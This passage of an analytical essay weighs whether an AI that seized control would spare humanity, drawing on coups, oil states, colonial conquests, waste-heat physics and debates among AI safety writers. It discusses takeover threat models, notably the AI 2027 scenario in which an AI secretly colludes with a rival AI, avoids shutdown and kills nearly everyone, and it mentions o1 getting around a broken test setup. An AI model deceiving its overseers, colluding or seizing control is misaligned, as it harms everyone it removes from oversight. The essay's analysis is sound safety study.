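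The soldiers and police obeyed up to a point, but many moved slowly and avoided using much force. Crowds gathered outside, staff barricaded doors, and some legislators climbed over the walls. At about one in the morning, the 190 legislators present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn, after about six hours (The New Indian Express' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026)), and nobody died.

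The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could act so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The motion needed 151 votes and would have failed if the soldiers had kept out or removed another 40 legislators. A few dozen robots that followed Yoon's orders exactly might have been enough to do that.

The court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges gave the most weight to his sending troops to stop the Assembly from working. They didn't consider an unlawful declaration of martial law an insurrection in itself.

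Other courts have examined more closely who was responsible. In November 2026 the Supreme Court held for the first time that the events amounted to an insurrection, and one justice called them a self-coup (Choi 2026, iNews24). In the same ruling, the court ordered a retrial for Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, because it wasn't satisfied that he was guilty of anything before the declaration. But it agreed that he had taken part afterwards, for instance by pressing ministers to sign the decree (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026).

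Yoon has appealed against his life sentence. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

Yoon's helpers also received prison sentences, with 30 years for his defence minister and 12 for the national police chief (*Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026)). Sentences like these give officers a reason to stall next time, because backing a failed self-coup could put them in prison for decades. It is hard to see what would deter an AI in the same way.

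But the soldiers' reluctance stopped a president from taking more power, and nobody had ordered them to massacre anyone. We can't be sure they would have refused such an order, since Egypt's security forces mostly obeyed at Rabaa. Some forces still obeyed Yoon weeks after his impeachment. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that presidential security officers illegally resisted attempts to arrest him. This was one of the offences for which he received a separate seven-year sentence.

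A massacre also takes fewer willing people than running a country does. Hoeffler cites research on Bosnia and Rwanda, where leaders struggled to get regular troops to kill civilians and recruited thugs instead, some of them from prisons. In Rwanda, about 10 percent of the perpetrators did 83 percent of the killing. If most soldiers refuse to kill, a ruler may therefore only need to find others who will, but he probably can't rule if most soldiers and officials refuse to recognise him.

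But Yoon's methods could have killed people without his intending it, because he risked a clash with nuclear-armed North Korea to win a dispute with his own parliament. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea before he declared martial law. The court found that he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)).

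### Rulers with mineral wealth

Greenblatt replied to the critics that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few citizens. An oil company can run a large field with a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, and the ruler can live on the royalties. Such a ruler could do without most of his subjects' labour, yet these rulers don't exterminate their populations.

Qatar's rulers could probably do without most of their citizens' labour. Citizens make up only about a tenth of residents, foreigners do most of the work, and gas pays for the government. The ruling family still gives citizens well-paid government jobs and free healthcare, and doesn't tax their incomes. Supporting them costs little compared with the income from gas, and attacking them would endanger the family.

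Equatorial Guinea offers a comparison within one country. Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled from 1968 to 1979, killed tens of thousands of people in a country of about 300,000, and roughly a third of the population fled. The economy, which depended on labor-intensive cocoa farming, collapsed. His nephew overthrew him and was still in power when companies found large oil deposits in the 1990s. The nephew's government has tortured opponents and stolen much of the oil money, but it has killed far fewer people, even though it has needed workers less than Macías did.

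A few cases can't settle the matter, and some research suggests that resource wealth does make violence more likely. Hoeffler's survey mentions Jeremy Weinstein's research on rebel groups, which suggests that rebels with foreign sponsors or income from minerals rely less on local people and can become more violent towards them. In 2013, Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young made a similar argument about governments. They found that states dependent on oil more often violate rights such as freedom from torture and political murder, and suggested that a government that doesn't have to tax people has less to lose by abusing them.

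The results for mass killing are mixed. Of the studies in Hoeffler's survey, one by Marie Besançon found some evidence that income from natural resources raises the risk of genocide, while one by José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship. Both used the same dataset, with a threshold of more than 300 deaths, and covered nearly the same years, so their results probably differ because of their statistical methods. Hoeffler warns that few studies in this field deal properly with reverse causation. For example, a massacre can ruin the rest of an economy and leave the country more dependent on oil.

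Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner have a more specific model, in which a group in power may kill members of another group to avoid sharing the country's wealth with them. Killing becomes more attractive when much of that wealth comes from natural resources, and less attractive when people's work is very productive. Comparing ethnic groups, they found that violence against civilians was more likely where there was oil, diamonds or good soil.

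In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sudan's army and allied militias attacked villages around the southern oilfields and drove tens of thousands of people away. The government did this because the villagers were in its way. It didn't need them, but it didn't need most people elsewhere in southern Sudan either.

So Greenblatt's reply seems right about whole populations but not about every person in them. In the inequality, a low *w* isn't enough to get most people killed, because their *g* and *d* are low too.

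The rulers in his examples also depend on other people more than an AI might. Even the ruler of an oil state needs soldiers, engineers and foreign customers. The evidence that foreign trade restrains rulers is weak, though. According to Hoeffler's survey, Barbara Harff found that genocide was less likely in countries more open to trade, but two other studies found no significant effect. Losing foreign customers would presumably matter most to a ruler whose income came almost entirely from exports.

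### Labour in Mexico and Peru, land in California

Conquest may be a better test than oil, because conquerors usually had much less in common with the people they defeated than dictators have with their own citizens. Some conquerors wanted workers, and others mainly wanted land.

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico from 1519 and Peru from 1532 were few and wanted to get rich without doing the work themselves. The crown granted many of them an *encomienda*, the right to demand labour or payments from the people of certain villages. A conqueror would have lost this income if all his villagers had died. The crown also left many local nobles in place to collect what the villages owed. From the 1570s, the government in Peru made villages send about 13,000 men a year to the silver mines at Potosí.

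The United States took California from Mexico in a war that began in 1846. Miners discovered gold there in 1848, and by 1860 California had about 380,000 residents, nearly all of them newcomers. Most wanted Native people's land, rivers and gold, and they could hire plenty of other workers. Native people who had lost their hunting grounds sometimes killed settlers' livestock for food, and the settlers often responded by attacking whole villages. The state borrowed more than a million dollars to pay for militia campaigns, and Congress later repaid much of it.

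The population figures don't show the contrast we might expect:

| | Population before | Population after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, 1519 to about 1605 | 5–25 million | about 1 million | 80–96% |
| Peru, 1520 to 1620 | about 9 million | about 600,000 | 93% |
| California, 1846 to 1870 | about 150,000 | about 30,000 | 80% |

The population figures for Mexico and Peru are very uncertain, especially the earlier ones, but the collapse was at least as bad where the conquerors wanted workers as where they didn't. Most of it came from smallpox, measles and other diseases to which people had no immunity. Smallpox probably reached Peru before the Spaniards did. Disease would have killed enormous numbers of people whatever the conquerors wanted, so we have to look at deliberate killing separately.

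The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militiamen and soldiers killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native people in California from 1846 to 1873, or 6 to 11 percent of the Native population in 1846. There is no comparable total for Mexico, but early estimates of the dead in the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521 run from about 100,000 to 240,000, including many who died of hunger and smallpox. That would be between 0.4 and 5 percent of the population of central Mexico. The Spaniards and their local allies also massacred people elsewhere, so the true share could be higher.

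The timing of the killing is more informative than these shares. In central Mexico, most of the large-scale killing was part of the conquest, and afterwards the Spaniards had a reason to keep people alive and working. In California, most of the killing came after the United States had taken control, and it continued for about 25 years. It was also worse in the north, where miners and ranchers were taking over the land, than in the south, where landowners had long relied on Native workers.

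That is some evidence that being useful protected people, but the protection was poor and sometimes absent. The Spaniards also wanted workers on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, which they began to settle in the 1490s. They worked the Taíno brutally in gold mines and killed others who resisted. As a result, only about 26,000 were left out of perhaps several hundred thousand by a count in 1514, four years before the first known smallpox epidemic there. The settlers needed workers, but they didn't need the Taíno to survive, and they replaced the dead with captives from other islands and enslaved Africans.

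Being useful could also be dangerous for Native people in California. An 1850 state law made it easy for settlers to force them to work, and kidnappers sometimes killed parents to sell their children.

The conquests differed in other ways. California's Native people lived in many small communities, which were easier to attack and harder to tax than the villages of an empire. Spanish friars campaigned against the worst abuses, and the crown passed laws against them, though settlers often ignored those laws. So the conquerors' aims can't explain the whole difference. But land mattered in Rwanda too. Hoeffler describes a survey of a community in the northwest of the country where researchers had identified only one resident as Tutsi. About 5 percent of the community died in the genocide, and many of the victims owned more land than their neighbours.

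### How far AI could end each kind of dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well mainly because they have needed people to run them. They think that need could disappear without any AI trying to seize power. Companies would replace workers with AI, and governments would replace officials and soldiers, because any that refused would lose out to rivals.

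In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and governments rely heavily on taxing people. A government that wants more revenue therefore has some reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues think that autocrats' need for educated citizens in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy there two generations later. If AI did most of the work, they argue, governments could tax AI profits instead, and might become as unresponsive to their citizens as some oil states.

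If the government shared the profits with everyone, which is one obvious remedy, people who had once paid for the state would depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs over the state.

Automating armies and police could matter more. At present a government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. An automated force would remove that check, along with the kind of half-hearted obedience that saved the Assembly in Seoul. Better surveillance could also stop protests before they started.

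Either change can matter without being complete. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. If an AI or a dictator still needed 1 percent of them, that would be 36 million people, or less than half a percent of the world's population. Those workers would have a good deal of bargaining power if they could organise, but their usefulness wouldn't protect the rest of the population.

The order in which AI replaces people could also matter. If it replaced soldiers first, rulers would still need workers but would no longer need their consent. People might then be like the men Peru's government sent to Potosí, whose labour gave rulers a reason to keep them alive but not to treat them well. If AI replaced workers first, the result might be closer to Qatar, where rulers don't need most citizens' labour but still find it wise to keep them content. At the moment AI is better suited to office work than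 to mining or soldiering, but armies could replace soldiers before robots can do every civilian job.

Automation alone wouldn't make a ruler independent of foreign partners. That would happen only if one country became self-sufficient and impossible to defeat, or if a single AI or government controlled the whole world.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing all this influence could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no one orders a massacre. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford food. Firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people used. Something like this happened in California, where direct killing accounts for only about 8 to 13 percent of the fall in the Native population between 1846 and 1870. The rest came from disease, hunger, forced labour and a collapse in births, much of it because settlers had taken the land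 Native people lived on.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is stronger as an account of why governments might stop listening to people than as a forecast of extinction. Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes, and they mostly neglect people or buy them off. But no oil state has had an automated army or wanted most of its citizens' land for something else. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while machines still needed human technicians and soldiers, people would keep some of their leverage.

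### How much of the restraint comes from dependence

Researchers haven't measured how much of rulers' restraint comes from needing people, which would be hard because rulers who need their subjects also tend to fear them and sometimes care about them. But the cases suggest that need accounts for more of the restraint against some harms than against others.

People who try to seize power need others to cooperate, which is a major obstacle. Yoon failed within hours because he needed soldiers and police to do things many of them didn't want to do. An AI with its own robots wouldn't need that cooperation, so the critics are right that this obstacle might not apply to it.

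Needing people's labour is probably not the main reason rulers spare them. If it were, oil states should be far deadlier than other dictatorships, and studies of mass killing don't show a consistent difference. Macías and the Khmer Rouge both needed workers and killed a large share of them anyway. A simpler explanation for why most rulers kill few of their subjects is that most subjects don't threaten them or have anything they badly want, while killing is risky and many people find it repugnant.

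The need for labour seems to matter most when a ruler wants what people have. The settlers in California had little use for most Native people, wanted their land and could kill them at little risk. In the inequality, *g* was high while *w* and *k* were low. An AI would be in much the same position if it had secure control of the world, had plans for most of its surface and had no use for human labour.

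An AI that wanted little from Earth would be more like the ruler of an oil state, and might have no more reason to exterminate people than Qatar's ruling family has. Human rulers may also have refrained from mass killing partly because they and their followers had some sympathy for their victims. We can't infer from these cases how an AI without sympathy would behave. Soares expects an AI to want nearly everything. If he is right, whether it would leave people alive depends largely on how much it would have to give up to do so.

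## After control is secure: what it would cost an AI to leave people alive

A junta has to live in the country it takes over, but an AI wouldn't need farmland or breathable air. Even with secure control of the world, it could kill everyone by building so much that people could no longer grow food or breathe. Soares and Greenblatt disagree about how likely an AI is to have a reason to prevent this, and how strong that reason would have to be.

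### How industrial growth could kill people

If robots did all the work, they could build more robots and factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. On Forethought's podcast in 2026, the physicist Damon Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and reached a similar figure. The robot economy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the fictional forecast that Greenblatt discusses, also doubles in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the human economy.

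These are estimates of what is possible, and nobody has built an economy like this. But the AI Futures Project points out that a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what this would do to a planet like Earth. In their simple model, the average surface temperature in kelvins is

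288 × (1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup>

Here *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, in the same units. *Q* is only about 0.04 today, so it barely affects the climate. From the model we can calculate how much it would have to grow to reach three thresholds that they discuss:

| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat compared with today | Doublings needed |
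|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | 510 times | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for people | 1,100 times | 10 |
| 42 °C | Earth loses much of its water | 4,300 times | 12 |

If a machine economy started at today's level of energy use and doubled it every year, it would produce this much heat in 9 to 12 years. At 2 percent growth a year, the average for human energy use since 1800, it would take more than 300 years. With yearly doubling, even an economy efficient enough to use a tenth as much energy would reach each threshold only a little over three years later. The oceans would slow the warming somewhat, but the model leaves out any extra warming from changes in the atmosphere.

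Clean energy wouldn't solve the problem either, since nuclear reactors release heat just as coal plants do. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the only extra heat comes from light that Earth would otherwise reflect. But covering the whole planet with perfectly absorbing panels would still warm it by about 27 °C and leave people nowhere to live.

An AI might eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave Earth in the dark, but heat from its industry would probably become deadly first. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that machines could take Mercury apart and build such a swarm in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last few. Christiano also thinks industry wrecking the climate is a more plausible danger than the Sun being blocked.

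The physics of waste heat is the step with the strongest evidence, but we can't infer from it whether an AI would let Earth get that hot. Space has more sunlight and more room to get rid of heat, so an AI would have good reasons to move its industry there. But an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to move before the heat started to harm its machines, and machines can probably stand more heat than people can.

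We know much less about whether AIs would want to grow this fast. Greenblatt argues that only some would have to want it, because those AIs would expand unless the others fought them or made a deal with them. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building more ambitious AIs because such AIs are more profitable. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

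He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and got the answer that way. This is evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but wanting all the energy of the Sun goes far beyond persistence.

### How small the cost might be

Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. He thinks keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

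An AI that plans to settle other galaxies would lose very little by waiting a year. The expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies out of reach, but this takes billions of years, so the AI would lose roughly one part in billions of what it could ever have.

Greenblatt imagines that the AI would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause if necessary to move people into them before continuing. Leaving Earth itself intact would take more time and resources, because the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. He thinks this would probably take less than a year longer and still mean giving up less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Feeding people would take almost no resources by comparison. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.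 Growing their food would take more energy than that, but still not much.

Earth is certainly a tiny part of what exists. The length of the delay is guesswork, since nobody has designed the shelters or knows how an AI would build its first spacecraft. One commenter thought that starting from the Moon or Mercury instead of Earth might cause delays harder to avoid.

The estimates also depend on the AI being patient. If an AI valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by about 0.4 percent, which is about four million times a billionth. An AI at war might also be unable to wait a month, as Christiano fears. So the figures apply best to an AI that has no rivals and doesn't mind waiting.

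Even a very weak wish to keep people alive might be enough for such an AI to spare them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well. If an AI's motives were even a little like this, people might survive, because nothing else it wanted would require killing them.

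### Why a low cost might not save anyone

Yudkowsky attacked a cruder version of this argument in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big*. Some people who favour rapid AI development had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. Yudkowsky replied that Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, he wrote, and Arnault won't send you that just because he can afford it.

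If Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that he could pay for. He would give you the money only if he had some reason to choose you. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted, and it would accept this only if it cared about something on Earth.

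Gains from trade would not necessarily give an AI a reason to leave people alive. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trading with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything, because of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes the neighbour will go on existing. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and the land and sunlight that keep the person alive would be worth $50. The AI gains more from trading with the person than from leaving them idle, but it gains even more from taking the land.

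Christiano and Greenblatt can accept all of this. They claim that an AI might care about people slightly, and that this would be enough because sparing people would take few of its resources. They don't claim that an AI would spare people for the second reason alone. So most of the dispute is about what it would mean for an AI to care slightly.

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a slight preference may get no resources at all. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her money on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having people around but like other things more, and use all the available matter for those.

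The reader added that even a tiny share of an AI's resources could be enormous. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, with roughly 100 billion stars.

Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up perhaps a billionth of whatever it had, however much that was. He agrees that an AI with only a shopper's kind of preference wouldn't save us.

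The difference is easy to write down. Let *R* be everything an AI could get, and *c* the fraction it would lose by sparing people. If the AI puts a fixed value *h* on human survival, it spares people only if

*h* > *cR*

If it will instead give up any share of its resources smaller than *s*, it spares them if

*s* > *c*

If an AI values humanity as much as some fixed amount of resources, people are in more danger the more the AI could gain elsewhere. If it could reach a billion galaxies and keeping people alive took a billionth of them, it would have to give up one galaxy, so an AI that valued humanity as much as a million stars would still let everyone die. If the AI would instead give up a fixed share of its resources, the size of the universe doesn't matter, and an AI willing to give up a millionth would be offering a thousand times what was needed.

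Greenblatt's evidence for the second kind of caring is that people have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The reader replied that this reluctance comes from a human failure to take large numbers seriously, which a superintelligence probably wouldn't share. No one has ever faced such a choice, so we don't know how firm the human preference is, and we know even less about an AI's.

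If weak motives to keep people alive matter, so do weak motives to use Earth for something else. An AI might slightly prefer to maximise the planet's economic output, or to fill it with a kind of life it liked better. Greenblatt accepts this but thinks the AI could usually do such things and still keep people alive somewhere else.

### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano argues that humanity, the only highly intelligent species we know of, cares a little about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what they want. AIs learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for seeming kind. He therefore thinks the chance that an AI would care a little could be 50 percent or somewhat lower, but he sees no good argument that it is close to zero.

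Soares doubts that people are kind in the way we would need an AI to be. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it our values instead of giving it what it wanted. An AI could care about "the preferences of weak agents" in countless ways, and he expects most of them to end with no people alive. Christiano replied that when ordinary people see that someone hates their help, they try something else. An AI could recognise that people don't want to die without perfectly understanding what they want.

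The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people and warp them into something it preferred, though he gave no firm probability. Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors weren't very clever, but developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If kindness made an AI do worse in training, further training might remove it.

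This evidence is thin. One species is a tiny sample, and current AIs may behave kindly because of motives that wouldn't last if they became much more powerful. The AI Futures Project says researchers have reached no consensus on what goals AIs that powerful would have.

### Whether someone else would pay

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them if somebody offered it enough in return. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that such offers would work, if the AI was open to them and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

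Aliens that the AI meets might reward it for sparing people. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each work out what the other would want and act on it. For example, Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their own AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and give it resources if it behaved well. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it put the chance at one in a million, and the reward was a thousandth of a universe, sparing people would be worth a billionth of a universe to it, which is more than it would lose from a month's delay.

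Soares objects that anyone rich enough to pay could spend the money on endless other things, and asks why they would choose us over giant gold obelisks. A commenter added that stored copies of people, which Soares expects an AI to sell, would appeal to more buyers than living people would. The commenter also argued that an AI would have to decide what to do with us before it knew whether any buyers existed.

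Greenblatt thinks the copies would save the AI less than this suggests, because it would still have to round people up to scan them, and most of the loss comes from that delay. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death.

Another commenter noticed that relying on simulations is somewhat circular. The simulations require people somewhere to have controlled their AIs, so the less likely people are to manage this, the less they can offer. No observations support any step of this argument, since nobody has met an alien or seen an acausal trade.

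### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and the AIs kill nearly everyone long after they have won. People last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. The leading American AI could perhaps attempt an open coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it gains influence as a trusted adviser instead. In 2029 it secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and a single AI called Consensus-1 replaces them both. By then diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people have come to trust the AIs, though everyone knows that people would lose a fight with them.

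By early 2030, robots and factories have filled their special zones and much of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live, and expands around them for about three months. It then decides that the people are too much in the way. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

The killing gives Consensus-1 more room but hardly any more power. A prediction of a bloodless takeover, based on past coups, would have been right for two and a half years, until almost everyone died.

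The story also illustrates some of Soares's doubts. Consensus-1 kills people even though it wants something a bit like them. It scans its victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival. It later creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does, because this satisfies some of its drives.

A story can't be evidence that any of this will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, but success with near-term forecasts is little evidence of how well anyone can predict a superintelligence's use of land. The AI Futures Project compares predicting the strategy of such AIs to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

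The deaths also depend on an assumption about what the AIs want. In the story, they care about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. According to a footnote, if Earth were special to the AIs, they could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. If they had been willing to give up a millionth of their resources for people, the same takeover could have left nearly everyone alive.
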